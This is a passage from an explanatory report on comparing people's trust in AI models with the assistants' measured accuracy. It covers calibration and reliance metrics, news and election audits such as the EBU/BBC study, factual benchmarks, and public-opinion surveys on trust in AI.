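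Many authors call the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Reliability" is an unfortunate name here, because it refers to an error in the reader's probabilities, not the assistant's accuracy. *Calibration in Context* uses the clearer names miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on how often the assistant is right, so the reader can't change it.

| Measure | Best possible | Reader A | Reader B |
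|---|---|---|---|
| Trust–accuracy gap | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Miscalibration part | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Discrimination part (subtracted) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty part | fixed at 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful set of forecasts should have a Brier score lower than the score's uncertainty component. Reader A's score equals that component, so her judgements are no more useful than a notice on the screen saying that the assistant is right 80% of the time.

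Reader B is worse calibrated but usually better off. If each reader follows every answer she thinks is more likely right than wrong, A follows all 100, including the 20 wrong ones, while B follows only the 80 right ones. B's miscalibration is also easy to correct. Once she learns that the answers she rates 0.7 are always right and those she rates 0.3 are always wrong, she can change the ratings to 1 and 0, and her Brier score falls to 0. Nobody can correct A's ratings this way, because she gave every answer the same number.

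B's poor calibration can still hurt her when mistakes do a lot of harm. Suppose following a right answer gains one point and following a wrong one loses three. An answer is then worth following only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. Reader A follows everything and scores 80 − 60 = 20 points. Reader B never puts the chance above 0.7, so she follows nothing and scores 0, even though she had picked out all 80 right answers. The Brier score in effect averages over every such threshold from 0 to 1, but someone who always faces the same stakes may care about only one of them.

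### Measuring what people do with advice

People rarely attach a probability to each answer they read, so researchers also study how people use advice. The standard method, the judge–advisor procedure, comes from research on advice between people. The participant (the judge) answers a question, sees the advice, and then answers again. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies applying this method to AI surged around 2020, typically using models that choose a label rather than write text.

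For numerical questions, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a city has 400,000 people, hears 600,000 from an assistant and settles on 550,000, the weight of advice is 150,000 / 200,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a weight of 0.75 may be wise or foolish. It also can't be used when the advice matches her first guess, because the denominator is then zero.

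Overreliance and underreliance rates take correctness into account. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people follow, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers they reject. If Readers A and B follow every answer they rate above 0.5, Reader A's overreliance rate is 100% and underreliance rate is 0%, while both of Reader B's rates are 0%.

Some papers use the same terms differently. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as following a larger share of the AI's advice than the share that is correct. It also shows that the total share followed is a poor measure of decision quality. Suppose an AI gives ten recommendations on yes-or-no questions, seven of them right, and a person follows seven. If she follows the seven right ones, all her final answers are correct. If she follows all three wrong ones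 and only four right ones, 40% of her answers are correct. If she follows 70% of the advice without being able to tell good from bad, she can expect 58% to be correct.

They propose a measure of quality, Q, which places a person's final accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst possible for someone who follows the same share of the advice and 1 is the best. The value of Q that indicates pure guessing changes with the share followed. In this example, someone who can't tell good advice from bad gets a Q of (58 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.3. If she followed half of the advice at random, she would get 0.5. So Q does not fully separate how well people choose which advice to follow from how often they follow it.

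### Counting only the disagreements

An overreliance rate can include cases in which the advice changed nothing. If someone already believes a wrong answer and the assistant repeats it, she will seem to have followed bad advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use the judge–advisor procedure and count only the questions on which the person's first answer and the advice differ in correctness. They calculate two rates:

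relative AI reliance = changes to the right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both would ideally be 1. The table gives the eight possible outcomes described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Ordinary rates | Schemmer and colleagues |
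|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
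| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

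The two rates together suggest that people could not recognise wrong advice, although the paper presents the 71.9% as a sign that they could. People kept their right answers in 71.9% of cases, so they gave them up for the AI's wrong ones in the other 28.1%. They switched to the AI's right answers almost equally often, in 29.6% of cases. Someone who switched at random in three disagreements out of ten would get nearly the same results. With highlighting, the switching rates were 38.9% for right advice and 30.5% for wrong advice, so that group may have been slightly able to tell the two apart. Adding the two relative rates is a quick check, because random switching on yes-or-no questions always makes them total about 100%.

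Other researchers have quickly adopted these measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance, compared with 13 that reported overreliance and eight that reported underreliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered first and then saw the advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also use both relative measures.

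Schoeffer and colleagues criticize that procedure because people may cling to a first answer once they have given it, and because many real decisions don't begin with an independent answer. Most people who ask an assistant about a medicine, for example, haven't written down a guess. Yet without a first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the assistant persuaded someone or the person would have given the same answer anyway.

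Raees and Papangelis add that most of these measures assume a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting it. But an assistant's reply may contain one good paragraph and one false claim, and the user may keep only the good part. Users can also check the reply. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people a language model's answers to eight medical questions, four correct and four wrong, and recorded their web searches and clicks on links as well as their agreement. When the display showed how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning, people checked less but did not agree more, so a measure of agreement alone would have missed the change.

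### Following at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

Counting how often people follow wrong answers can also lead to the wrong remedy. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting its wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves the contradiction by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

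Suppose a person and an AI both answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the AI on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on the last 10. The person then decides which answer to submit on the 30 questions where they differ. She can't tell who is right and takes the AI's answer on 15 of them, so she gets 10 of the 20 that only the AI had right and keeps 5 of the 10 that only she had right.

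| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| γ, the reliance level | Share of disagreements in which she takes the AI's answer | 15 / 30 = 0.5 |
| R₀, the baseline | Score from always taking the AI's answer or always her own, whichever is better | 80 |
| R, the benchmark | Best score from choosing case by case with all the available information | 90 |
| Rᵐ | Best score for someone who must follow the AI at her rate, γ | 60 + 15 + 10 = 85 |
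| S | Her actual score | 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 |

The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 5 / 10 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − S) / (R − R₀) = 10 / 10 = 1.0

She loses five correct answers by following the AI too seldom and ten by choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ gives its share of what case-by-case choice could add to the baseline. Telling her the AI's overall accuracy might prevent the smaller loss, but preventing the larger one requires something that shows her when the AI is likely to be wrong.

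Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this did little harm. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

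The size of the discrimination loss depends on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. The main reanalysis assumed that an ideal decision-maker could have known the recorded outcomes, which overstates what anyone could achieve and so inflates the loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

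A second reanalysis is relevant to the judge–advisor procedure. It used a study by Fogliato and colleagues, who asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Only some participants gave a first answer before they saw the AI's, and they had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than the others. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

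A single figure for appropriate reliance combines how often people follow advice (rate) with how well they tell right advice from wrong (discrimination). If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who follows half of its advice at random acts appropriately in 50% of cases, and someone who follows 90% at random does so in 74%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination.

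Raees and Papangelis do not list the two losses among the common measures. The losses are harder to calculate than a simple rate. Guo and colleagues also designed them for a choice between two answers, so they don't yet cover someone who combines her own view with part of an assistant's reply.

### Answers, people, assistants, countries and years

Most of these measures are about single answers. Researchers can also test whether trust tracks reliability across people, assistants, countries or years. For each unit they take average trust, T, and accuracy, R, and fit a line:

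T = α + βR

The slope β is how many points higher trust is when accuracy is one point higher, and the intercept α is the line's value for trust when accuracy is zero. A perfect match has β = 1 and α = 0. Even then, trust tracks reliability only if differences in reliability cause the differences in trust.

A good result at one level is weak evidence of a good result at another. Suppose one assistant is right on 90 of 100 answers and another on 60 of 100. A user rates her trust in every answer from the first at 0.9 and every answer from the second at 0.6. Her trust matches each assistant's overall accuracy, but her AUC within each one is 0.5 because she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A researcher who pooled all 200 answers would get an AUC of 0.70 and might wrongly conclude that she can spot errors.

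Conversely, a user can tell right answers from wrong ones within each assistant and still trust the worse assistant more. Suppose a second user rates her trust in the better assistant's right answers at 0.6 and in its wrong ones at 0.1, and her trust in the worse assistant's right answers at 0.8 and in its wrong ones at 0.3. Her AUC is 1 within each assistant, but her average trust is 0.55 in the better assistant and 0.60 in the worse one.

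Averages over people can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time, and half its users trust it at 100% while the other half trust it at 40%. Their average trust is 70%, which matches the assistant's accuracy, but each user's trust is off by 30 points. A test across people would compare each person's trust with the accuracy of the answers that person received. That accuracy varies because people ask different things.

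Countries and years can also give opposite results, as in these invented figures.

| | Accuracy, year 1 | Trust, year 1 | Accuracy, year 2 | Trust, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 80% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Country Q | 60% | 70% | 70% | 80% |

Within each country, trust rises by ten points when accuracy rises by ten, so the slope across years is 1. Between the countries, the slope is −1 in both years, because people in P get better answers and trust them less. The gap is −30 points in P and +10 in Q in both years. A researcher would conclude that trust follows accuracy from one country's yearly figures alone, but would conclude the opposite from comparing the two countries in a single year.

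## How is the actual reliability of an assistant established?

Every measure of trust and accuracy depends on someone marking the assistant's answers, and careful markers can arrive at very different figures. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good judged 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which error rates reached 48%. Both figures may well be correct, because a voter guide can contain dozens of claims and so has more chances to include an error than an answer about a single fact, such as a registration deadline.

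Accuracy varies with the language, the version of the model and settings such as whether the assistant can search the web, so a figure like "right 80% of the time" means little without these details. Researchers measure accuracy mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and audits, in which people put realistic questions to the products and check the replies. Benchmarks can be repeated quickly and with the same questions for every model. Audits give a closer picture of the replies users receive, but they are slow and the marking takes more judgement.

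### Benchmarks of factual knowledge

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that tests whether a model can recall facts and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. They penalise wrong guesses but not refusals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs it and publishes three figures for each model:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

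net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, with 68%, but third for net score, with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. From these figures, we can estimate how many questions out of 100 each model got right, got wrong or left unanswered.

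| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

(The second row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Someone who put all 100 questions to both models would get about nine more right answers from Claude, and 17 more wrong ones. Which model is more reliable depends on what users were asked to estimate. Their estimates should be compared with the last column if they were asked how likely a given answer is to be right, and with the first column if they were asked how often the assistant could answer their questions.

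The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a model that knows little can still score low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The benchmark's questions are also harder than most of what people ask. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. It keeps some questions private in case companies train their models on the published ones. There is little sign of such training, since net scores on the private and published questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

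Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On Google's FACTS benchmark, the older model GPT-5 scored 77.7% on the search section and 55.8% on the memory section, according to The Decoder. Companies' own figures can also change for reasons that outsiders can't check. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was 4.2% in the first version of the announcement, 2% a few hours later, and then 4.2% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test run. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that OpenAI had not even disclosed how many questions the test contained.

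Some benchmarks use everyday questions. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on questions that people in the UK might ask about public services, and concluded that the models' inconsistency made them hard to rely on. One model told a pregnant woman that she could claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. That mistake would barely change the average score for the whole test, though it could matter a good deal to her.

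### The EBU and BBC audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits of assistants' answers about the news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports results from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added local questions.

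In all, 271 journalists marked more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The main figures come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. For each answer, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues with its accuracy, sources, separation of fact from opinion, context, and attribution of opinions to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

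Reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). When smaller issues were included, 81% of answers had a problem. Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope after his death, and one of those answers also gave the date of his death.

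The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. Benchmarks that reward a model for admitting ignorance may therefore reward behavior that users of the free products seldom saw in 2025.

The audit's figures are an imperfect guide to ordinary use. The journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which few users would do. The EBU suspects that this request caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems, because Gemini often claimed to draw on a broadcaster without linking to it. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which probably helped the assistants. The organisers also had to choose the questions well in advance, so they included fewer developing stories, which assistants handle worst.

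The audit is also less precise than its 2,709 answers suggest. They give a good picture of how four assistants handled those 30 questions, but 30 is a small sample of everything people ask about the news. Results also varied widely between broadcasters. The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with significant accuracy issues ranged from 8% to 40%. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) gives the German broadcaster's own figures as 53% and 29%. Each broadcaster marked only about 120 answers to the shared questions, and some journalists may have been stricter than others, so the EBU warns against using the results to rank countries or languages.

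An assistant's reliability probably varies with the language it is used in. In the EBU audit, assistants were more likely to include links to sources when they answered in English. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions in IFPG's election audit of 151,872 answers.

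### Which answers count as right?

An answer can be entirely true and still count towards the 45% because it has no links. Most news reports led with that figure, and EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), put it in the headline, so a reader could easily mistake it for the share of answers that get the facts wrong.

Suppose a user thinks an assistant's answers about the news have a 70% chance of being right. The table compares her estimate with four figures from the same audit. The second figure comes from adding up the journalists' ratings of general accuracy.

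| What counts as a right answer | Share of answers | Her trust–accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| No issue of any kind | 19% | +51 points |
| Completely accurate | 50% | +20 points |
| No significant issue of any kind | 55% | +15 points |
| No significant problem with accuracy | 80% | −10 points |

She trusts the assistants far too much by the first standard and slightly too little by the last. Anyone who compares the audit with a survey of public trust, such as the one the BBC published alongside it, should first choose a row that fits the survey's wording. If the survey asked whether people expect AI to get the facts right, the 20% is a closer match than the 45%, which is the wrong figure to use because so much of it concerns sources. The answers of people who took "right" to mean free of any mistake should be compared with the 50%.

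The ranking of the assistants also changes with the definition. Gemini looked by far the worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, but it did best on general factual accuracy alone. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 94 of Gemini's 675 answers (14%) and in 135 of ChatGPT's 678 (20%). When misquotations are included, the rates for all four assistants are between 18% and 22%.

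Longer answers are more likely to fail when a single error fails the whole answer. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has only a 67% chance of being entirely true. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, used this kind of standard in 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of answers about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, in the same research, nearly 36% of answers to questions about elections contained a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

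### Old models and later audits

The EBU's figures describe products that have since changed. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default when the broadcasters tested it, and OpenAI had replaced that with GPT-5 before the report came out. OpenAI has since moved to GPT-6 and Google to Gemini 4. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The top score was 33 in an April 2026 edition, 44 in September and 54 in November, with a different model leading each time. The November score was on the harder set of questions.

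News answers may not have improved at the same pace. The EBU could compare two rounds of answers only for the BBC, the first from December 2024 and the second from about six months later. The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance. The BBC had also used paid versions of some of the assistants in the first round and only free ones in the second.

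The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. The evidence on newer models comes from other organisations, which asked different questions and scored the answers differently, so their results can't simply be treated as an update to the EBU's.

| Audit | What counted as an error | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
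| Forum AI, news, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | 9% | 25% | 41% | – | 43% |
| IFPG, voting, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated information | about 10% | – | about 33% | about 25% | – |

Claude did badly in both audits, although a Claude model had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The audits cover current news and election rules, where finding a recent page may matter more than broad knowledge, and several models share the Claude name. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed some of the election findings. Even so, it would be unwise to infer a product's accuracy on everyday questions from its rank on a benchmark of difficult facts.

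Questions built around falsehoods produce different results again. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about false claims on controversial topics, and they repeated the claims 35% of the time on average. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a newer test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A survey that asks people how far they trust "AI" doesn't separate chatbots from these summaries.

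### Full Fact's repeated questions

Most audits ask each question once. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun asking the same ones every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks. Fact checkers marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They used five criteria:

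- factuality, meaning that the claims are true and represent the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources, limits and uncertainty
- timeliness, meaning that the information is current
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation

Only factuality and timeliness bear directly on reliability. The other three criteria belong to the wider idea of trustworthiness.

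Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes gave old policies or figures as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all four nations. The models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and in one of these a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

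Asking a chatbot the same questions every day shows how much the result of a single test can depend on its date. If a chatbot gets a question right on 60 days out of 70, an auditor who asks once will record either 100% or 0% for that question, while the typical user has about an 86% chance of a right answer. But repetition does not make the questions more representative of what people ask. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, all on the same 22 subjects.

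An earlier trial by the charity names the models. From February 2026, Full Fact (2026) put claims that it was about to check to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini, and in five months it listed 39 major errors. Of these, 33 came before Full Fact had published its own article on the claim. Grok was involved in 23 of those 33 and ChatGPT in nine. Gemini 2.5 Flash was involved in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. (The numbers add up to more than 33 because several models often made the same mistake.)

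These counts can't be turned into error rates without the total number of answers. The claims were also unusually hard, since many concerned fake or mislabelled pictures that had only just appeared online. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had reached the models through an API, a connection meant for software developers, which doesn't reproduce what ordinary users see. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. By then, however, Gemini could find Full Fact's articles. Full Fact defended its method by saying that outsiders can't tell which version of a model people are using in an app.

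### Weighting questions by how often people ask them

Most benchmarks and audits count every question equally, but people ask some questions far more often than others. To reflect this, a researcher can weight each kind of question:

accuracy in use = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of users' questions that are of kind i, and rᵢ is the assistant's accuracy on that kind.

The EBU published the share of answers with significant problems, leaving sourcing aside, for the six questions that caused the most trouble and the six that caused the least. The worst was whether Trump was starting a trade war (48%), and the best was how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup (9%). The average is about 44% for the six hard questions and 15% for the six easy ones. Counting all 12 equally gives 29.5%. If 80% of what people ask resembles the easy questions, the figure is

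0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 44 ≈ 21%

and if 80% resembles the hard ones, it is about 38%. The assistants' answers are the same in all three calculations.

Weighting can also change which assistant comes out ahead, as in this invented example.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Equal weights | 80% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 86% |
| Assistant B | 85% | 70% | 77.5% | 82% |

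Good weights are hard to find because the companies hold the records of what people ask, so auditors often use search data instead. Which?, a British consumer organisation, tested five AI tools on 15 personal finance questions chosen from search trends, and the EBU started from the searches of broadcasters' audiences. Choosing popular questions keeps out obscure ones, but it doesn't give the most popular question more weight than the fifteenth. People may also ask a chatbot things they would never type into a search engine.

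When reliability is compared with one person's trust, each kind of question should be weighted by how often she asks it. A student who mostly asks about settled history and a trader who asks about this week's tariffs can use the same assistant, trust it to different degrees and both be well calibrated. Weighting by frequency doesn't account for how much harm an error does. Questions about drug interactions may be rare, so a researcher who cares about harm would need to report results for them separately, because thousands of easy questions would obscure them in an overall score.

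### What people get out of an assistant

The questions in even a well-chosen set are usually clear and complete, but real users don't always write that way. Andrew Bean, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has led two studies of this problem, a review of hundreds of AI tests and a randomised experiment on medical advice with 1,298 people. The review found that almost all the tests had weaknesses that undermined the claims based on them, as reported in Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests*.

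Bean and colleagues gave participants descriptions of ten medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, and a control group used any other source they liked. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

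Part of the loss occurred because people often left out details that the models needed. Users also might settle on the wrong condition even when a model had mentioned the right one among several.

The 94.9% figure applies to better descriptions than these users wrote, and the 34.5% figure includes their own mistakes in choosing between the suggestions, so neither is the assistant's reliability for them. To judge whether their trust in the answers was justified, a researcher should measure the accuracy of the replies they actually received. To judge whether they were right to consult the assistant at all, the researcher should compare their final decisions with those of the control group. Newer models may narrow the gap between the two figures by asking better follow-up questions, but testing them without users, on complete descriptions, would not show this.

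## What do people say about trusting AI, and does it match what they do?

To compare trust in AI with its accuracy, researchers measure accuracy with audits and benchmarks, and trust mostly with opinion surveys. Few of these surveys are as large as *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 people in most countries. The samples matched each country's adults on age, gender and region, with some exceptions, such as slightly too few people over 65 in eight countries.

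The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, which funded the survey together with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI. The university team says it worked independently, and the results don't look like advertising, since the main finding is that most people are wary. KPMG's interest may still help explain why the survey covers whether people accept and adopt AI in detail but includes very little on how often they think it is right.

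### Four figures for trust

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system" because one expects it to work well. They count both relying on the system's output and giving it information as being vulnerable. Their main question was "How willing are you to trust AI?", asked about a particular application, with seven possible answers from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". They also asked people whether they agreed with statements about what AI systems are like. News reports could quote any of four results as the level of public trust.

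| What people rated | Result | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ability: accurate, reliable output and a helpful service | 65% | Anyone who at least "somewhat" agreed |
| Safe and ethical use: secure, fair, harmless, respectful of privacy | 52% | Anyone who at least "somewhat" agreed |
| Trustworthiness: both sets of statements together | 58% | Anyone who at least "somewhat" agreed |
| Willingness to trust: relying on output and sharing information | 46% | Anyone at least "somewhat" willing |

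The first three are opinions about AI systems, and the fourth is about what the respondent would do. Someone who thinks an assistant is usually right but expects the company to store her medical questions will agree with the statements about ability and disagree with some of those about safety. She may also be willing to rely on its answers but unwilling to tell it anything personal, so her score for willingness to trust would fall somewhere in the middle.

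None of the four is a probability that an answer is right. Each is a share of people, and the same share can go with very different beliefs. Suppose the 65% who credit AI with technical ability think, on average, that it is right 75% of the time, and the other 35% think it is right half the time. The average belief is then

0.65 × 75 + 0.35 × 50 ≈ 66%

But if the first group thinks AI is right 95% of the time and the second group thinks 80%, which a demanding person might well call unreliable, the average is

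0.65 × 95 + 0.35 × 80 ≈ 90%

The survey result would be 65% in both cases, so it can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate. The EBU's journalists, for example, found no significant problem with accuracy in 80% of news answers. The 15-point difference doesn't show that the public trusts assistants too little, because the 65% is a percentage of people and the 80% is a percentage of answers.

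### What is "AI" in the question?

Gillespie and colleagues explained what they were asking about more clearly than most pollsters do. They gave everyone a definition of AI, then randomly assigned each person to answer questions about generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general. Each person read a short description before answering.

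| Subject | Willing to trust |
|---|---|
| AI in healthcare | 52% |
| AI in general | 45% |
| Generative AI | 44% |
| AI in human resources | 42% |

The published 46% is an average over all four versions, so roughly three-quarters of the people surveyed were not thinking about anything like ChatGPT. Even the generative version covers pictures, music and computer programming as well as answers to questions. The healthcare version describes a tool that a doctor uses, and Gillespie and colleagues suspect that its higher score partly reflects trust in doctors. The generative version's 44% is the best of these figures for assistants, though some of these people may have been judging AI-made images.

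When a poll doesn't define AI, respondents use their own definitions. In February 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Only 29% mentioned chatbots, and another 6% mentioned generative AI or language models. The other answers listed in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) include robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), search engines (3%), and a few mentions of scams, driverless cars and robocalls. Another 4% said something negative about AI. Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust AI may therefore be thinking of *The Terminator* rather than a recipe from ChatGPT, in which case their response doesn't measure trust in an assistant's answers.

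The same survey shows that general opinions of AI can be a poor guide to everyday use. About half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, but 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expect a positive one. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do and are also more likely to expect harm from it. They could be worrying about jobs or fake videos, and neither worry is a reason to doubt a chatbot's answer to a factual question.

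### Scales and cut-off points

When surveys ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement, some respondents are known to tend to agree whatever it says. That tendency would raise the first three Melbourne figures more than the fourth, because only the fourth came from a question about willingness. The form of the questions may therefore explain part of the gap between the 58% who call AI trustworthy and the 46% who would trust it.

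The choice of which answers to count matters even more. Gillespie and colleagues report that 54% of people are "wary" of trusting AI, combining the 35% who are unwilling with the 19% who are neither willing nor unwilling. A writer could instead group that 19% with the people who are willing and report that nearly two in three people are not unwilling to trust AI. The average answer was close to the middle of the scale for three of the four subjects.

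Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, of whom 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Among these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% found it somewhat helpful. The share who found it helpful is therefore 95% if "somewhat helpful" is counted and 47% if it is not.

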